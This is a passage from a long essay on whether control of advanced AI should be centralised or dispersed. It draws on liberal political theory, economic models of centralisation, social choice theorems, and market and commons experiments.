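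Unequal wealth distorts the bargains too. Krier admits that a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute at a low price because he needs money now. Who holds which rights at the start therefore matters, and Krier leaves that question to existing law and democratic politics. He would give poor people vouchers for AI agents or a basic allowance of computing power, and he notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. A reader commenting on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, worried that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system and bribe the regulators. Phones are also a poor comparison because they do not negotiate with one another. In a negotiation, an agent that is only slightly better may win most of the gain.

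The hardest problem is making rulers keep their promises, because no court outside the state can hold a government to a deal as a court can hold a haulier. Krier, following Acemoglu, argues that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later. He hopes that public prices would make theft more visible and that automated audits would expose corruption. Both would help where someone independent can act on what they reveal. In A, the committee controls the auditing systems, the residents have nothing to withhold from it, and any deal lasts only as long as the committee likes. An elected assembly could also break its deals if voters let it.

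Bargaining suits B much better, but it could also end B. A company might offer every resident a fair price for permanent control of her AI system. Each sale would be voluntary and would leave the seller richer, but the last one would turn B into A. No seller would have much reason to consider how her sale affected the others. Liberals have long addressed this problem with rights that nobody may sell, such as the right to vote, but such a rule has to come from outside the bargaining.

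### Power that people can challenge

Even if A's residents had no complaint about how the committee treats them, they would be unfree by the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's definition. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will. The slave of a kind master who leaves him alone is unfree because the master could change his mind. But a law can interfere without dominating anyone if the people subject to it can force those in power to take account of their interests and opinions. Elections give people some of this power. Pettit adds that people must also be able to challenge particular decisions, much as an editor can challenge an author's text.

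Pettit's account is the closest of the five to a control-based definition of misalignment, because it does not depend on whether those in power treat people well. Ostrom distinguishes law as command, which people can only obey, from law as rules they are free to dispute. Following the historian Harold Berman, he traces the origins of Western law to 1075, when Pope Gregory VII set out to make the Church independent of kings and emperors. From then on, people could dispute which authority had the right to do what.

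With AI, people would often be challenging decisions that no official made in person. If a system stops a disabled woman's benefits, she has to learn that it did so and why, find someone outside the benefits office who can overturn the decision, and get the mistake corrected for others in her position. An AI advocate could draft her appeal in minutes, but AI agents could also send more appeals than anyone could read, as happened to the town's planning office. And if the tribunal uses the same AI model as the benefits office, it may repeat the office's mistake.

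By Pettit's standard, the committee fails however kind it is. The elected assembly also fails unless courts it does not control can stop it, because a majority could otherwise treat everyone else as it pleased. B does better but may still fail. Pettit worries about domination by private parties as well as by the state, so a company that owns every depot and pays most of a town's wages may also have too much unchecked power.

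The main weakness of contestation is that a challenge can block or amend a plan but not produce one. If everyone can challenge everything, a clinic or a housing scheme may never open. Pettit denies objectors a veto and asks whether the losing side could reasonably attribute its defeat to bad luck, without suspecting a hostile power behind it. Somebody has to apply this test, and people must then be able to challenge whoever does.

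### Spreading the capabilities themselves

The right to challenge a government may be worth little to people the government does not need. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine start from this worry, which Duvenaud shares, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series named after the supposed curse of oil wealth. They want to prevent AI catastrophes with protective technology, spread AI that makes ordinary workers more productive without replacing them, and strengthen democratic institutions.

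Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, makes a related proposal in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). What he calls *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, means developing protective technologies faster than those that help attackers. His examples include cleaner indoor air, vaccines, secure software and tools for checking claims online. His political argument is that people who can easily defend themselves do not need a powerful protector. He cites Switzerland, where mountains helped small self-governing communities survive.

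People in a society without a central controller can steer it through what they can do for themselves and refuse to do for others. A worker with her own AI system can leave a bad employer and start a business, and a town that can run its own models can turn down a supplier. People ruled by a committee lack this power, and so do people ruled by an assembly, who have only their votes. People can keep steering this way as long as their capabilities stay roughly balanced.

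But capabilities do not stay dispersed on their own. The largest AI models need very expensive data centres, and a firm with a better model can spend its profits on building the next one. Many tools also help attackers as much as defenders. For example, a program that finds software flaws can help an owner repair them or a thief break in. Even if every worker has an excellent AI system, employers may prefer to use the AI without the worker.

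### A virus from one laboratory

None of the five ideas ranks A above B, although removal alone would accept an assembly that commands everything as long as voters can dismiss it. Weakest-link harm is a much more serious problem for all five. For example, if a thousand laboratories in B could make a deadly contagious virus, one accidental or deliberate release would kill millions.

If a minister neglects inspections and an epidemic follows, voters can dismiss her, but by then it is too late to reverse the epidemic. The prospect of dismissal may make her more careful, but voters have no such influence in other countries where an epidemic might start, because they cannot vote there.

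Krier concedes that bargaining does not work on terrorists. Someone who wants to release a pathogen has no interest in a deal, so the state has to stop him. Careless laboratories could in principle pay for the risk they create, but a company worth £10 million can lose at most £10 million, even if its accident costs £1 trillion. The law could require every laboratory to buy insurance, though that would be a general rule rather than a bargain.

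Paying for protection is difficult as well, because everyone benefits whether or not they contribute. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay from the research organization Forethought, examines goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as preventing human extinction. In a simplified version of its argument, a million people each value a pound spent on a shared good at a thousandth of a pound spent on themselves. If they all give a pound, each person gets shared goods they value at £1,000. But each person's own pound adds only a tenth of a penny to that, so each does best to keep it and let the others pay. Forethought had hoped that very capable AI would solve this problem through voluntary contracts, but found it surprisingly hard to escape. People might even alter themselves so that they no longer cared about the shared good and had no reason to pay for it. Forethought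 tentatively favours spreading power widely while allowing a government to tax people for the shared goods they vote for. This conclusion depends on what people will want, and Forethought notes that the argument fails for some kinds of preferences.

Under mutual adjustment, several bodies can inspect the same laboratory. If a regulator, an insurer and a university each overlook one dangerous laboratory in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three overlook only one in a thousand. This doesn't help with a laboratory that none of them covers, and careless laboratories may move to wherever the rules are weakest. McGinnis accepts that in defined circumstances officials need the power to use legitimate coercion to provide enough of a public good.

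Contestation justifies such coercion but offers few ways to carry it out. A laboratory that could kill everyone at will has everyone at its mercy, so in Pettit's terms a rule against holding the virus protects freedom, provided that people can also challenge the rule. But prevention often depends on secret monitoring, and people cannot challenge a decision they do not know about. Ostrom warns that limits on the courts and privileges for the executive allow "conspiracies of silence".

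Dispersing capabilities makes the danger worse in one way, since every additional laboratory that can make a dangerous virus might release it. But defensive technology can let most people stop a harm that would otherwise take everyone's cooperation to prevent. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, air filters that stop 90% of transmission in the places where 80% of it happens would prevent 72% of infections. Each patient would then infect about 0.84 others, and the outbreak would die out even if the remaining places did nothing. Defensive technology offers no comparable protection against some other weapons, and it would do little against the home-made nuclear bombs that Bostrom imagined.

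The committee in A could close all thousand laboratories tomorrow, which is an advantage if the committee is competent and means well. But if it kept one laboratory for its own purposes, no outside inspector could examine it, and nobody could correct the committee's mistakes. B could instead adopt a general rule against making the virus, enforce it through overlapping inspectors and open courts, and install filters widely. This would need some compulsion and the cooperation of other countries, but nobody would have to direct the whole society.

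### Keeping power dispersed

A critic can reply that the compulsion brings the central controller back. Somebody has to enforce the rule about laboratories and stop the company that buys up everyone's AI systems, and whoever is strong enough to do that may be strong enough to take over. Krier, for example, expects the state that guarantees his framework to become leaner and gradually automated. A small government whose police and courts run on AI needs the cooperation of very few people. If one group commanded all those systems, B's guarantor would be much like A's committee.

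The usual liberal answer is to divide enforcement power among several bodies. James Madison, a framer of the American Constitution, wrote of "supplying by opposite and rival interests, the defects of better motives", and Ostrom regards this as the organizing principle of American federalism. State and national governments each enforce their own laws directly on individuals, so neither depends on the other to act and neither holds all the power. Courts can refuse to apply a law that the legislature had no authority to pass. A competition authority in such a system can investigate a company, but the courts can overturn its fines and the legislature can cut its budget. Anyone trying to misuse the whole system would have to win over several bodies at once.

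Constitutional limits help restrain those in power before any conflict begins. Popper noted that most constitutions require far more than a simple majority to amend, and he thought that no majority, however large, should be able to give up the power to dismiss governments peacefully. Belangia's *Plato contra Popper on ‘Who should rule?’* quotes his view that the basic problem of politics is how to design institutions so that even incompetent and dishonest rulers cannot do too much harm. A constitution could apply this to AI by forbidding any one office to control the AI systems of both the police and the courts.

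Rivals can also check one another without any common authority. If ten equally strong firms control AI and one of them doubles its strength, the other nine together are still more than four times as strong. But each would rather leave the resisting to the others, so they would need to agree in advance on what would trigger a joint response. They could do nothing about a firm that suddenly became stronger than all of them combined. Developers could avoid such leaps by releasing every new model to everyone and making each one only slightly better than the last. The balance would then depend on developers in every country going slowly, and somebody would have to verify that they did.

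Rivals may collude instead of checking one another. Ostrom points out that producers in a free market have reason to form cartels, and that courts damage competition if they enforce cartel agreements like ordinary contracts. McGinnis is more hopeful about a monopoly in one part of society, because its opponents can challenge it from another, such as politics or the law.

All of these checks have relied on written rules and on officials and soldiers who can refuse unlawful orders. Obedient AI systems would not refuse, so divided government would protect B only if courts, police forces and local governments ran separate AI systems that no single office could instruct or switch off.

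## Formal models of when control should be central

Separate courts, police forces and local governments are harder to capture, but they also duplicate work and make conflicting decisions. Economists have built models of when one decision-maker does better than several. These models show which assumptions the case for centralizing depends on, but they cannot prove that a real society should centralize.

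### Two cafés and a headquarters

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model how AI might change when control should be central. In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers, and either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns her own.

A manager may spend months learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can describe that effort well enough to reward it. The three therefore choose how hard to work before they bargain over the earnings. Someone with more to fall back on if the talks fail can demand a larger share, and so has more reason to work hard. In the model all three cooperate whoever owns the cafés, so ownership affects earnings only through this bargaining.

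The model divides the earnings using the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory. Each of the three receives the average of what they add when they join the business, taken over all six possible orders of joining. The model also assumes that the managers cannot do business with each other without headquarters. A manager therefore completes the full team in two of the six orders, joins only headquarters in one, and adds just what she could earn by herself in the other three.

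Two numbers describe the business. The gain from coordination, λ, is how many times as much a person's extra effort is worth when the same people control both cafés instead of one, and it is at least 1. The other, α, is between 0 and 1 and measures what a manager achieves alone in her café as a share of what she and headquarters would achieve there together.

Let *v* be what an extra hour of a manager's work adds when she and headquarters run only her café. The full team has both cafés whoever owns them, so that part of her reward is the same either way. The rest of her reward for the hour is

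λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if she owns hers.

Central ownership gives her more reason to work when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which is the same as

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés. If the condition holds, headquarters and both managers try harder under central ownership, and the chain earns more. The chain can also earn more under central ownership below the threshold, if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

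Suppose a manager can achieve a fifth as much alone, so α = 0.2 and the threshold is 1.6. If *v* is £60, a manager who owns her café gets £10 + £6 = £16 for the extra hour. Under central ownership she gets £15 if λ is 1.5, £16 if it is 1.6 and £20 if it is 2. The threshold rises to 4 if she could do everything alone, while any gain from coordination is enough to favour central ownership if she could do nothing alone.

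The chain can earn more without the managers being better off. Suppose the three together earn £120 an hour. Headquarters and one manager could earn £60 with one café or £90 with both, headquarters alone could earn £30 with both, and a manager alone could earn £12 with her own. Under the formula, each manager gets £36 if the managers own their cafés and £20 if headquarters owns both, while headquarters gets £48 in the first case and £80 in the second. In the model the three choose the owner together at the start, so headquarters could pay the managers for giving up their cafés, but people whose society centralizes little by little usually get no such offer.

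### Knowledge that cannot leave the café

The model treats the local knowledge Hayek described as a second kind of asset. Each manager knows things about her neighbourhood that she cannot hand over, and her café is worth nothing to anyone who lacks that knowledge. If one manager stays away, headquarters still owns her café but cannot use it. Joint control of both cafés then gives headquarters and the remaining manager no advantage, so λ drops out of the comparison. A manager's reward is *v*/6 under central ownership and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if she owns her café, or £10 against £16 in the example. Headquarters has the same incentive either way. Local ownership is therefore better however much there is to gain from coordination, unless a manager can achieve nothing alone.

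AI can reverse this result by turning what a manager knows into something headquarters can own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's head office may now learn more from sales data about local stock, or about one customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, than a shopkeeper knows. Once the knowledge can be transferred along with the café, the earlier condition applies again. With λ = 2 and α = 0.2, headquarters then replaces the managers as the better owner, even though the cafés themselves have not changed.

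AI can also spread knowledge outwards from the centre. If it puts the expertise of headquarters into a program that any café can use, small owners may not need to belong to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this, but still expect central control to prevail where local businesses depend heavily on one another.

Even if every manager could hand over her knowledge, nobody at headquarters might have time to use it. The model therefore also considers a chain of *N* similar cafés whose headquarters can handle only *K* of them. Central ownership is then better if

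λ > (*N*/*K*) · (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For a hundred cafés and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can keep track of only ten needs a λ of about 12, which is hardly plausible. One that can keep track of all hundred needs only 1.2, less than the 1.6 needed for two cafés. So AI that lets a headquarters keep track of everything helps the largest organizations most. But the formula assumes that the gain from coordination is the same for any number of cafés, and in a real chain the hundredth café may add little.

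### What the model leaves out

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several forces that could keep decisions local. People may stay better at reading faces, handling rare cases that leave little data, or knowing their own unusual tastes. AI systems may also need to share out decisions among themselves, because no plan foresees everything and messages take time to travel. A rover on Mars, for example, cannot wait for instructions from Earth. Competition law can block mergers, data rules can let customers take their records to a rival, and people may want a human judge to pass sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the first two forces to matter in fewer cases as AI improves. They also think local decisions may do better in turbulent periods, so the path towards central control may not be smooth.

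Their model measures only total earnings. That suits a café chain, whose members all want money, but a society has no single scale for adding the value of one person's prayers to that of another's parties. The managers can leave, while the residents of society A, where nine people direct every AI system, have nowhere else to work. Headquarters in the model also never abuses its position or makes a disastrous mistake.

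The model also treats knowledge as something that either can or cannot be handed over, but real managers can choose what to tell. In *When does coordination require centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) study a company whose division managers know their own conditions, favour their own divisions and can say whatever they like. In their model, a greater need for coordination makes managers communicate better with one another but worse with headquarters. A headquarters that cares a great deal about coordination will often override local wishes, so a manager has reason to exaggerate to get some of what she wants. Managers who must fit in with each other gain less by exaggerating. Local control can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important, contrary to what a reader would expect from λ alone.

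In Alonso and colleagues' model, an independent headquarters does better than local control when managers are sufficiently biased towards their own divisions and the need for coordination is large enough. Managers also tell such a headquarters more than they tell each other, so it may understand local conditions better than they do although it observes nothing itself. An AI system that reads every till receipt would leave managers less to hide, but they would still have reasons to hide what receipts don't record, such as how hard they could work if they had to.

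### Whether computing can replace trading

A separate dispute concerns the knowledge that AI would have to collect. In a reply to Acemoglu, *How Much Information Do Markets Require?*, Albrecht (2023) argues that faster computers do not affect one of Hayek's main claims, that markets need very little information. In his example, three buyers would pay up to $3, $2 and $1 for a good, and three sellers would accept no less than $0, $1 and $2. At a price of $1.50, the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. Each trader can check that this suits her by comparing the price with her own limit, which only she knows. Announcing the whole outcome takes six numbers, the price and what five of the six traders trade, since the sixth trader's trade follows from the others.

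Mount and Reiter proved in 1974 that no arrangement can reach efficient outcomes with less information than a competitive market needs, and Jordan proved in 1982 that any other such arrangement needs more. A planner could at best copy the market, and Albrecht asks why anyone would then want one, since she could also turn the system to her own advantage.

But the theorems rank arrangements by how much information they need, not by how hard that information is to send. If a million extra numbers can be sent with almost no effort, a planner who needs them is at very little disadvantage. The theorems also concern markets in which prices reflect everything that matters, but no price reflects the noise of lorries outside a school. Albrecht calls the setting very stylized. His stronger objection is that his six traders know exactly what the good is worth to them, while nobody knows that about a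 product that does not exist yet.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, which replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, uses the Walkman as an example. Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched the portable tape player in 1979 over the objections of the rest of the company. Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a player that could not record. On this view, people came to want the Walkman partly because it existed, so better software could not have found that demand in the surveys, and an entrepreneur who risks money on an idea creates knowledge whether she succeeds or fails.

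Dickinson made a similar point about his fire insurance. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, borrows a smaller example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, in which a walker learns what a can of sparkling water is worth to her only when a café offers her one for $1.49 on a hot day. Kiesling concludes in *AI and Economic Calculation* (Knowledge Problem) that computing with data cannot replace such discoveries.

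Some of these critics also say that machines will never match human judgement, which is the weaker part of their case. Cosmos Institute describes a bank manager who senses from a client's posture and speech that something is wrong with his business. It argues that more processing power could not replace her judgement, because she draws on years of involvement in the town and would suffer for a bad loan. But Polanyi once thought that no instruction could replace a driver's skill, and the Cosmos essay admits that self-driving cars now work very well. *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational*, a working note that takes Hayek's side, concedes that the argument may apply to less as software masters one skill after another. Davidson's claim that AI can only look backward relied on the language models of 2023. An AI system that sells things and observes the results learns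 from its own ventures, much as a shopkeeper does.

Davidson's argument about firms is more robust. He argues that large companies can plan successfully only because they buy and sell in outside markets. A chain that owns bakeries can see whether they waste money by comparing their costs with the price of bread from other bakers. A company that owned the whole economy would have no outside prices to compare. Davidson cites General Motors, which built central controls in the 1920s and discovered in the downturn of 1924 that it had no reliable figures on how many of its cars were selling. Its president then set up a system of dealer reports and paid an outside firm for data on new registrations. So even if Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right that AI will favour larger firms, it does not follow that one firm or ministry could run the whole economy.

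Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reply that a planner can calculate substitutes for market prices. A *shadow price* is the amount by which one more unit of something would improve the best possible plan. Suppose a planner has 100 kilos of tin. Each kilo is worth £5 in solder, but the solder factories can use only 60 kilos, and the rest is worth £3 a kilo in cans. The best plan puts 60 kilos into solder and 40 into cans. An extra kilo would go into cans, so the shadow price of tin is £3. If the solder factories expand and can use 120 kilos, all the tin goes to them and the shadow price rises to £5. The can makers learn from the higher price that they should economize, without knowing why it rose. They could then use what they know about their own factories, as Hayek wanted.

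Calculating a central plan may be feasible. Dapprich and Greenwood cite a projection that a modern supercomputer could produce a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes, although researchers have so far calculated plans only for small test economies. Such plans cover whole sectors of industry and do not include instructions for each factory.

The example also assumes that somebody knows tin is worth £5 in solder. Dapprich and Greenwood would find this out by letting people spend tokens on consumer goods. Planners would raise the token price of anything that ran short, and make more of it if its price exceeded its cost. This answers the objection about known goods quite well, but only by bringing back something very like a consumer market. They leave open what would motivate people to use shadow prices well or to invent anything, since nobody could own a share in a socialist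 enterprise.

Nine people directing every AI system in society A could also run experiments. They might let a thousand laboratories try out new products and learn from the failures. But an idea that the nine considered foolish would never get a trial, and Morita's colleagues considered the Walkman foolish. In society B, where millions of people and firms direct their own AI systems, an inventor needs only one person willing to risk money on her. That advantage would remain even if AI judged ideas better than any banker, as long as it was sometimes wrong. No formal model discussed here includes this kind of discovery, and *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* acknowledges that its simulations do not either.

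### Who would hold the centre

Acemoglu doubts that AI could do everything a market does, but his main objection would stand even if it could. In Diplomatic Courier's *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023), he recalls the famine of the early 1930s, which killed five million Ukrainians. Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible from the region, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation, and a better computer would have helped him take more.

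In all the models of headquarters and managers, the centre wants the organization to do well, so they don't cover cases like this. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss politics separately, and argue that the danger depends less on centralization itself than on whether people can hold those in charge to account. They also warn that people who expect AI to make the decisions may see less reason to study, which could weaken the civic skills needed for accountability.

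Acemoglu worries as much about private centres as about a communist one. Google and Microsoft, which he saw as leading the field in 2023, make money by centralizing information, and he can easily imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from a single model. He therefore wants regulation to keep information and power dispersed, whereas Hayek's followers have usually treated regulation as a threat to that dispersal. A society with thousands of independent councils and firms could still suffer from a shared source of error.

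### Five jurisdictions and one mistake

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that the best way to organize separate efforts to solve a problem depends on how those efforts combine. In a *best-shot* case, one success is enough for everybody, as when any country that finds a vaccine can share it. In a *weakest-link* case, one failure can harm everybody, as when a virus escapes from a single laboratory. Hirshleifer imagined a round island on which each citizen maintains a stretch of the sea wall, so the island's protection from flooding depends on the lowest stretch.

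In the best-shot case, harm occurs only if all five fail, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. In the weakest-link case, harm occurs if any of the five fails, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A single centre that decides for all five, and is as reliable as each of them, fails with a probability of 30% in both cases.

| Arrangement | Harm if one success is enough | Harm if one failure hurts everyone |
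|---|---|---|
| Five independent countries | 0.24% | 83% |
| One centre | 30% | 30% |
| Five countries that all rely on one AI model and fail together | 30% | 30% |
| Five countries that fail or succeed together one time in ten | 3.2% | 78% |

Five governments that rely on the same model count as one centre for this purpose, even though each has its own parliament. If the shared model makes all five succeed or fail together even one time in ten, the chance that they all fail rises about thirteenfold, from 0.24% to 3.2%.

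Many public decisions are of neither kind, because each country mostly bears the consequences of its own mistakes. On average, 1.5 of the five countries suffer under either arrangement. When the countries decide independently, one or two usually fail and the others can learn from them. When one centre decides for all of them, either none suffer or all five do, and if all five do, they have no neighbour's success to learn from.

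The weakest-link figures are the best formal argument for a centre, but the five countries would do as well without one if each brought its own risk of failure below about 7%. Overlapping inspectors could achieve this, as they could for the laboratories. If each country had three inspectors, each missing a danger 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, a country's risk would fall to 2.7% and the chance that at least one of the five fails would fall to 13%. A centre with three such inspectors would do better still, with a risk of 2.7%, but it would have to give up some control because the inspectors would need to be independent of the centre that pays them.

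The problem gets harder with more countries. If there were two hundred, each would have to keep its risk below 0.2% to match a centre that fails 30% of the time. Widely shared standards and help for the least capable countries would therefore do more good than further improvements in the best ones. These standards can be general rules. A common standard could do harm in a best-shot problem, because five countries that follow the same rule for finding a vaccine may all miss it.

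"Humanity steers" thus describes different activities in the two cases. In best-shot problems, people steer by trying many things separately and copying what works, while in weakest-link problems they agree on a minimum and make sure that nobody falls below it. Neither activity requires humanity to have a collective will, which economists have shown is hard to construct.

### Whether a people can have one will

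Three residents of a town disagree about how to use a piece of land. Ann ranks a depot first, then a market hall, then a park. Ben ranks the hall first, then the park, then the depot. Carla ranks the park first, then the depot, then the hall. A majority prefers the depot to the hall (Ann and Carla), the hall to the park (Ann and Ben), and the park to the depot (Ben and Carla), so every option loses to another. If the town votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, which means that whoever sets the order of voting determines which option counts as the town's choice.

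The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He looked for a rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for the group and meets four conditions:

1. It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
3. How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
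4. No single person's preferences always prevail.

*Arrow's theorem* is the result that no such rule exists. Any rule that meets the first three conditions makes somebody a dictator. The theorem applies to a committee of nine as much as to a population of millions, because the majority preferences of nine people can form a cycle, as those of the three residents do. An AI system that knew every citizen's ranking perfectly would not help, since the proof already assumes that the rule has all the rankings.

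Arrow's theorem gives the liberal objection its most exact form. If steering means following one consistent ranking of everything a society might do, and the rule for producing that ranking must meet Arrow's other conditions, then steering requires a dictator. An advocate of steering who claims to know what humanity wants on every subject is either using a rule with a flaw that somebody can exploit or passing off one person's ranking as everybody's.

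The theorem does not rule out more modest kinds of steering. Majority voting works between two options, such as keeping a government or dismissing it, although choosing a replacement may bring the problem back. It also works when the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. If residents differ only about how many lorries a day should pass the school, the number favoured by the middle voter beats any other. A rule could also take account of how strongly people feel, which a ranking does not show, but somebody would then have to compare one person's feelings with another's, and people would have reason to exaggerate.

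The economist James Buchanan questioned in 1954 whether the missing ranking was a loss. He argued that only individuals have preferences, and that it makes no sense to demand that a society be consistent as if it were a person. He also saw an advantage in majorities that contradict themselves. A majority with one settled ranking could impose it on the same minority for ever, but if majorities shift, each policy is provisional, and people who lose this year may win with other allies next year.

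On Buchanan's account, "humanity steers" can mean that people keep trying and replacing policies without all sharing a goal. This account fits the control-based definition of misalignment. It also comes from within the liberal tradition, yet it undermines the first premise of the liberal objection, that steering needs a common aim.

His defence works only for decisions that people can reverse. If the town builds a park this year, it can build a market hall there later. If it sells the land for ever, whichever majority happened to exist on the day of the sale settles the matter. Some decisions about AI could also be irreversible, such as giving a system control that nobody can take back. A society without a settled will has a particular reason to require more than a bare majority for these decisions, and to keep as many others as possible open to change.

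The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even unanimous wishes can conflict with freedom. In his example, one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, could go to a prude, to a man who enjoys such books, or to nobody. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, because it would do him good, and would otherwise like to read it himself. If each man may decide what he reads, the prude's refusal ranks nobody reading the book above the prude reading it, and the other man's choice ranks the other man reading it above nobody reading it. Yet both would rather the prude read it than the other man. These three rankings form a circle, like the votes on the land.

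Sen proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over one private matter each. In his example, a prude does not want to read a book and another man does, but both would rather the prude read it than the other man. A central AI system that carried out every unanimous preference would therefore give the book to the prude. So "humanity steers" cannot mean that every unanimous wish must prevail, unless people are willing to give up the right to decide private matters for themselves.

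The two men could make a deal in which the prude promises to read the book and the other man promises not to. AI advocates of the kind Krier imagines could arrange such deals easily. But to enforce the deal, somebody would have to watch what both men read, which would intrude on each man more than the other's taste in novels does. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in 1974 that rights should limit the options a society ranks rather than enter the ranking itself. People first exercise their rights, which settles some facts, such as who reads what, and society then chooses only among the possibilities that remain.

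Nozick's solution suits a liberal order very well, but it depends on which choices count as private. If nearly everyone chooses the same AI adviser, their mistakes will coincide, as they do in the five countries that rely on one model, and people who chose differently will share the consequences. Choosing an adviser can therefore affect others, even though it looks as private as choosing a novel.

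## Experiments and field studies of central and local authority

The formal models assume, for instance, that traders find the right price and that neighbours will overuse a lake they share. Economists and political scientists have tested several of these assumptions on students, farmers, collectors and government officials. They have also tested AI programs that help groups of strangers find something they can agree on.

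### Markets with secret valuations

Hayek's claim that prices coordinate people who know little about one another is the easiest part of his case to test. In laboratory experiments, the economist Vernon Smith gave each buyer a secret value for an imaginary good and each seller a secret cost. The buyers and sellers then called out bids and offers, and after a few rounds prices usually settled near the level at which supply matched demand. In *Markets as Economizers of Information*, a chapter first published as an article in 1982, Smith (2010) complained that economics had plenty of theories and few ways of choosing between them. He called Hayek's claim the "Hayek hypothesis" and found that the laboratory results supported it.

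Researchers score such markets by *efficiency*, the share of the largest possible total gain that the traders achieve. In Albrecht's example of six traders, the largest possible gain is $4. If the buyer who values the good at $1 buys from the seller whose cost is $0, and the $3 buyer buys from the $1 seller, the total gain is $3 and the market is 75% efficient.

*Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, by Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, reviews experiments run outside the university. The economist John List ran several at conventions where people trade sports memorabilia. Twelve dealers sold an imaginary good from their usual tables to twelve visitors who walked around haggling, and the best outcome required seven trades. Efficiency averaged 90% over five rounds and 95% over the last three. Markets with only four sellers, each with three units, did just as well, so a market can be efficient without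 many sellers.

Some markets did worse. Children under 13 averaged 69%, although children who traded often in real life reached 89%. African villagers with little market experience gained less from trading, and their prices did not converge. When List and a colleague let four sellers meet in private, some of them colluded, which raised their own earnings but reduced the total.

These experiments support Hayek's account of how prices pass on knowledge, but they do not test his claim that competition creates it, because the experimenters told each trader what the good was worth. The experiments also did not compare markets with a central planner. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues say that comparing markets with no trade is something of a straw man, and suggest that future experiments could let a committee set the price.

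The traders also harmed nobody else. In an experiment published in 1983, the economist Charles Plott made every trade reduce the earnings of the other people in the room. The traders ignored the damage and traded too much. A tax on each trade removed most of the loss, and so did a fixed number of licences that traders could sell to one another. A plain cap on the number of trades worked less well, because the trades went to the quickest traders rather than those with the most to gain. Like the toll on the bridge, the tax and the licences limited the harm without anyone having to decide who should trade.

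### Eight people and a shared pool

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this claim in *Covenants with and without a Sword* by comparing groups that could talk, groups whose members could punish one another, and groups that could do both. None of the groups had an outside ruler.

Each of eight players divided tokens between a safe market with a fixed return and a shared one that paid less per token as the total in it rose. If the group put *X* tokens into the shared market, each token earned 18 − *X*/4 points more there than in the safe one. The group's gain was therefore

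*X*(18 − *X*/4),

which is largest at *X* = 36, where it equals 324. Suppose the group has reached that point and one player owns 4 of the 36 tokens. If she puts in 4 more, her own gain rises from 36 points to 64, while the others lose 32 between them. Eight players who all reason like this end up with 8 tokens each in the shared market. The group then gains 128 points, about 40% of what it could have had.

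In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) explained that players who could neither talk nor punish did even worse than this at first. In other sessions the players met face to face and then returned to their terminals to decide in private. These groups agreed on how much each player should invest, mostly kept to it, and scolded the cheats they could not identify when the total came out too high. They earned far more than the players who could not talk, although game theory predicts that talk will change nothing when nobody can enforce a promise.

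Punishment without talk was much less useful. Players could pay a fee to fine somebody else, and they did so often enough to reduce overuse, but the fees and fines cost more than they were worth. A few of the fines looked like revenge. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, reaching 90% of the best possible outcome even after subtracting the fines. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a news release, reports a similar pattern in a later computer game. Participants moved figures around a screen to harvest tokens, and talking helped them more than penalties did.

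These results contradict Hobbes for small groups of students who can see one another. The 90% figure may overstate the benefits of self-government, however, because the groups chose whether to adopt fines, and those that did may have been more cooperative to begin with. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) avoided this problem by first using a game to sort cooperative and uncooperative players into separate groups. They then gave the groups rules with monitoring, rewards and punishments. Even the uncooperative groups contributed a great deal when the rules were fixed and the punishments high, but they failed to reach high cooperation when they could vote on the rules. So a group can make good rules for itself only if some members want the common good, and a group without such members may do better under rules that somebody else imposes.

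A study in Colombia seems to contradict this. In five villages that depended on a forest, people played a similar game about how long to spend gathering wood and could talk between rounds. In five other villages, the researchers announced an outside regulation that limited everyone to the ideal amount. The villagers under the regulation took more than those who had talked. But the regulation was weakly enforced. The chance of an inspection was 1 in 16 per round, so a fine of £16 would deter a risk-neutral villager no more than a certain charge of £1. The regulation may also have replaced a sense of duty with a price, an effect other researchers have found. The experiment shows that a badly enforced outside rule can work less well than a conversation, and many distant governments do enforce their rules badly. It provides little evidence about rules that are enforced well.

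### Canals, forests and police forces

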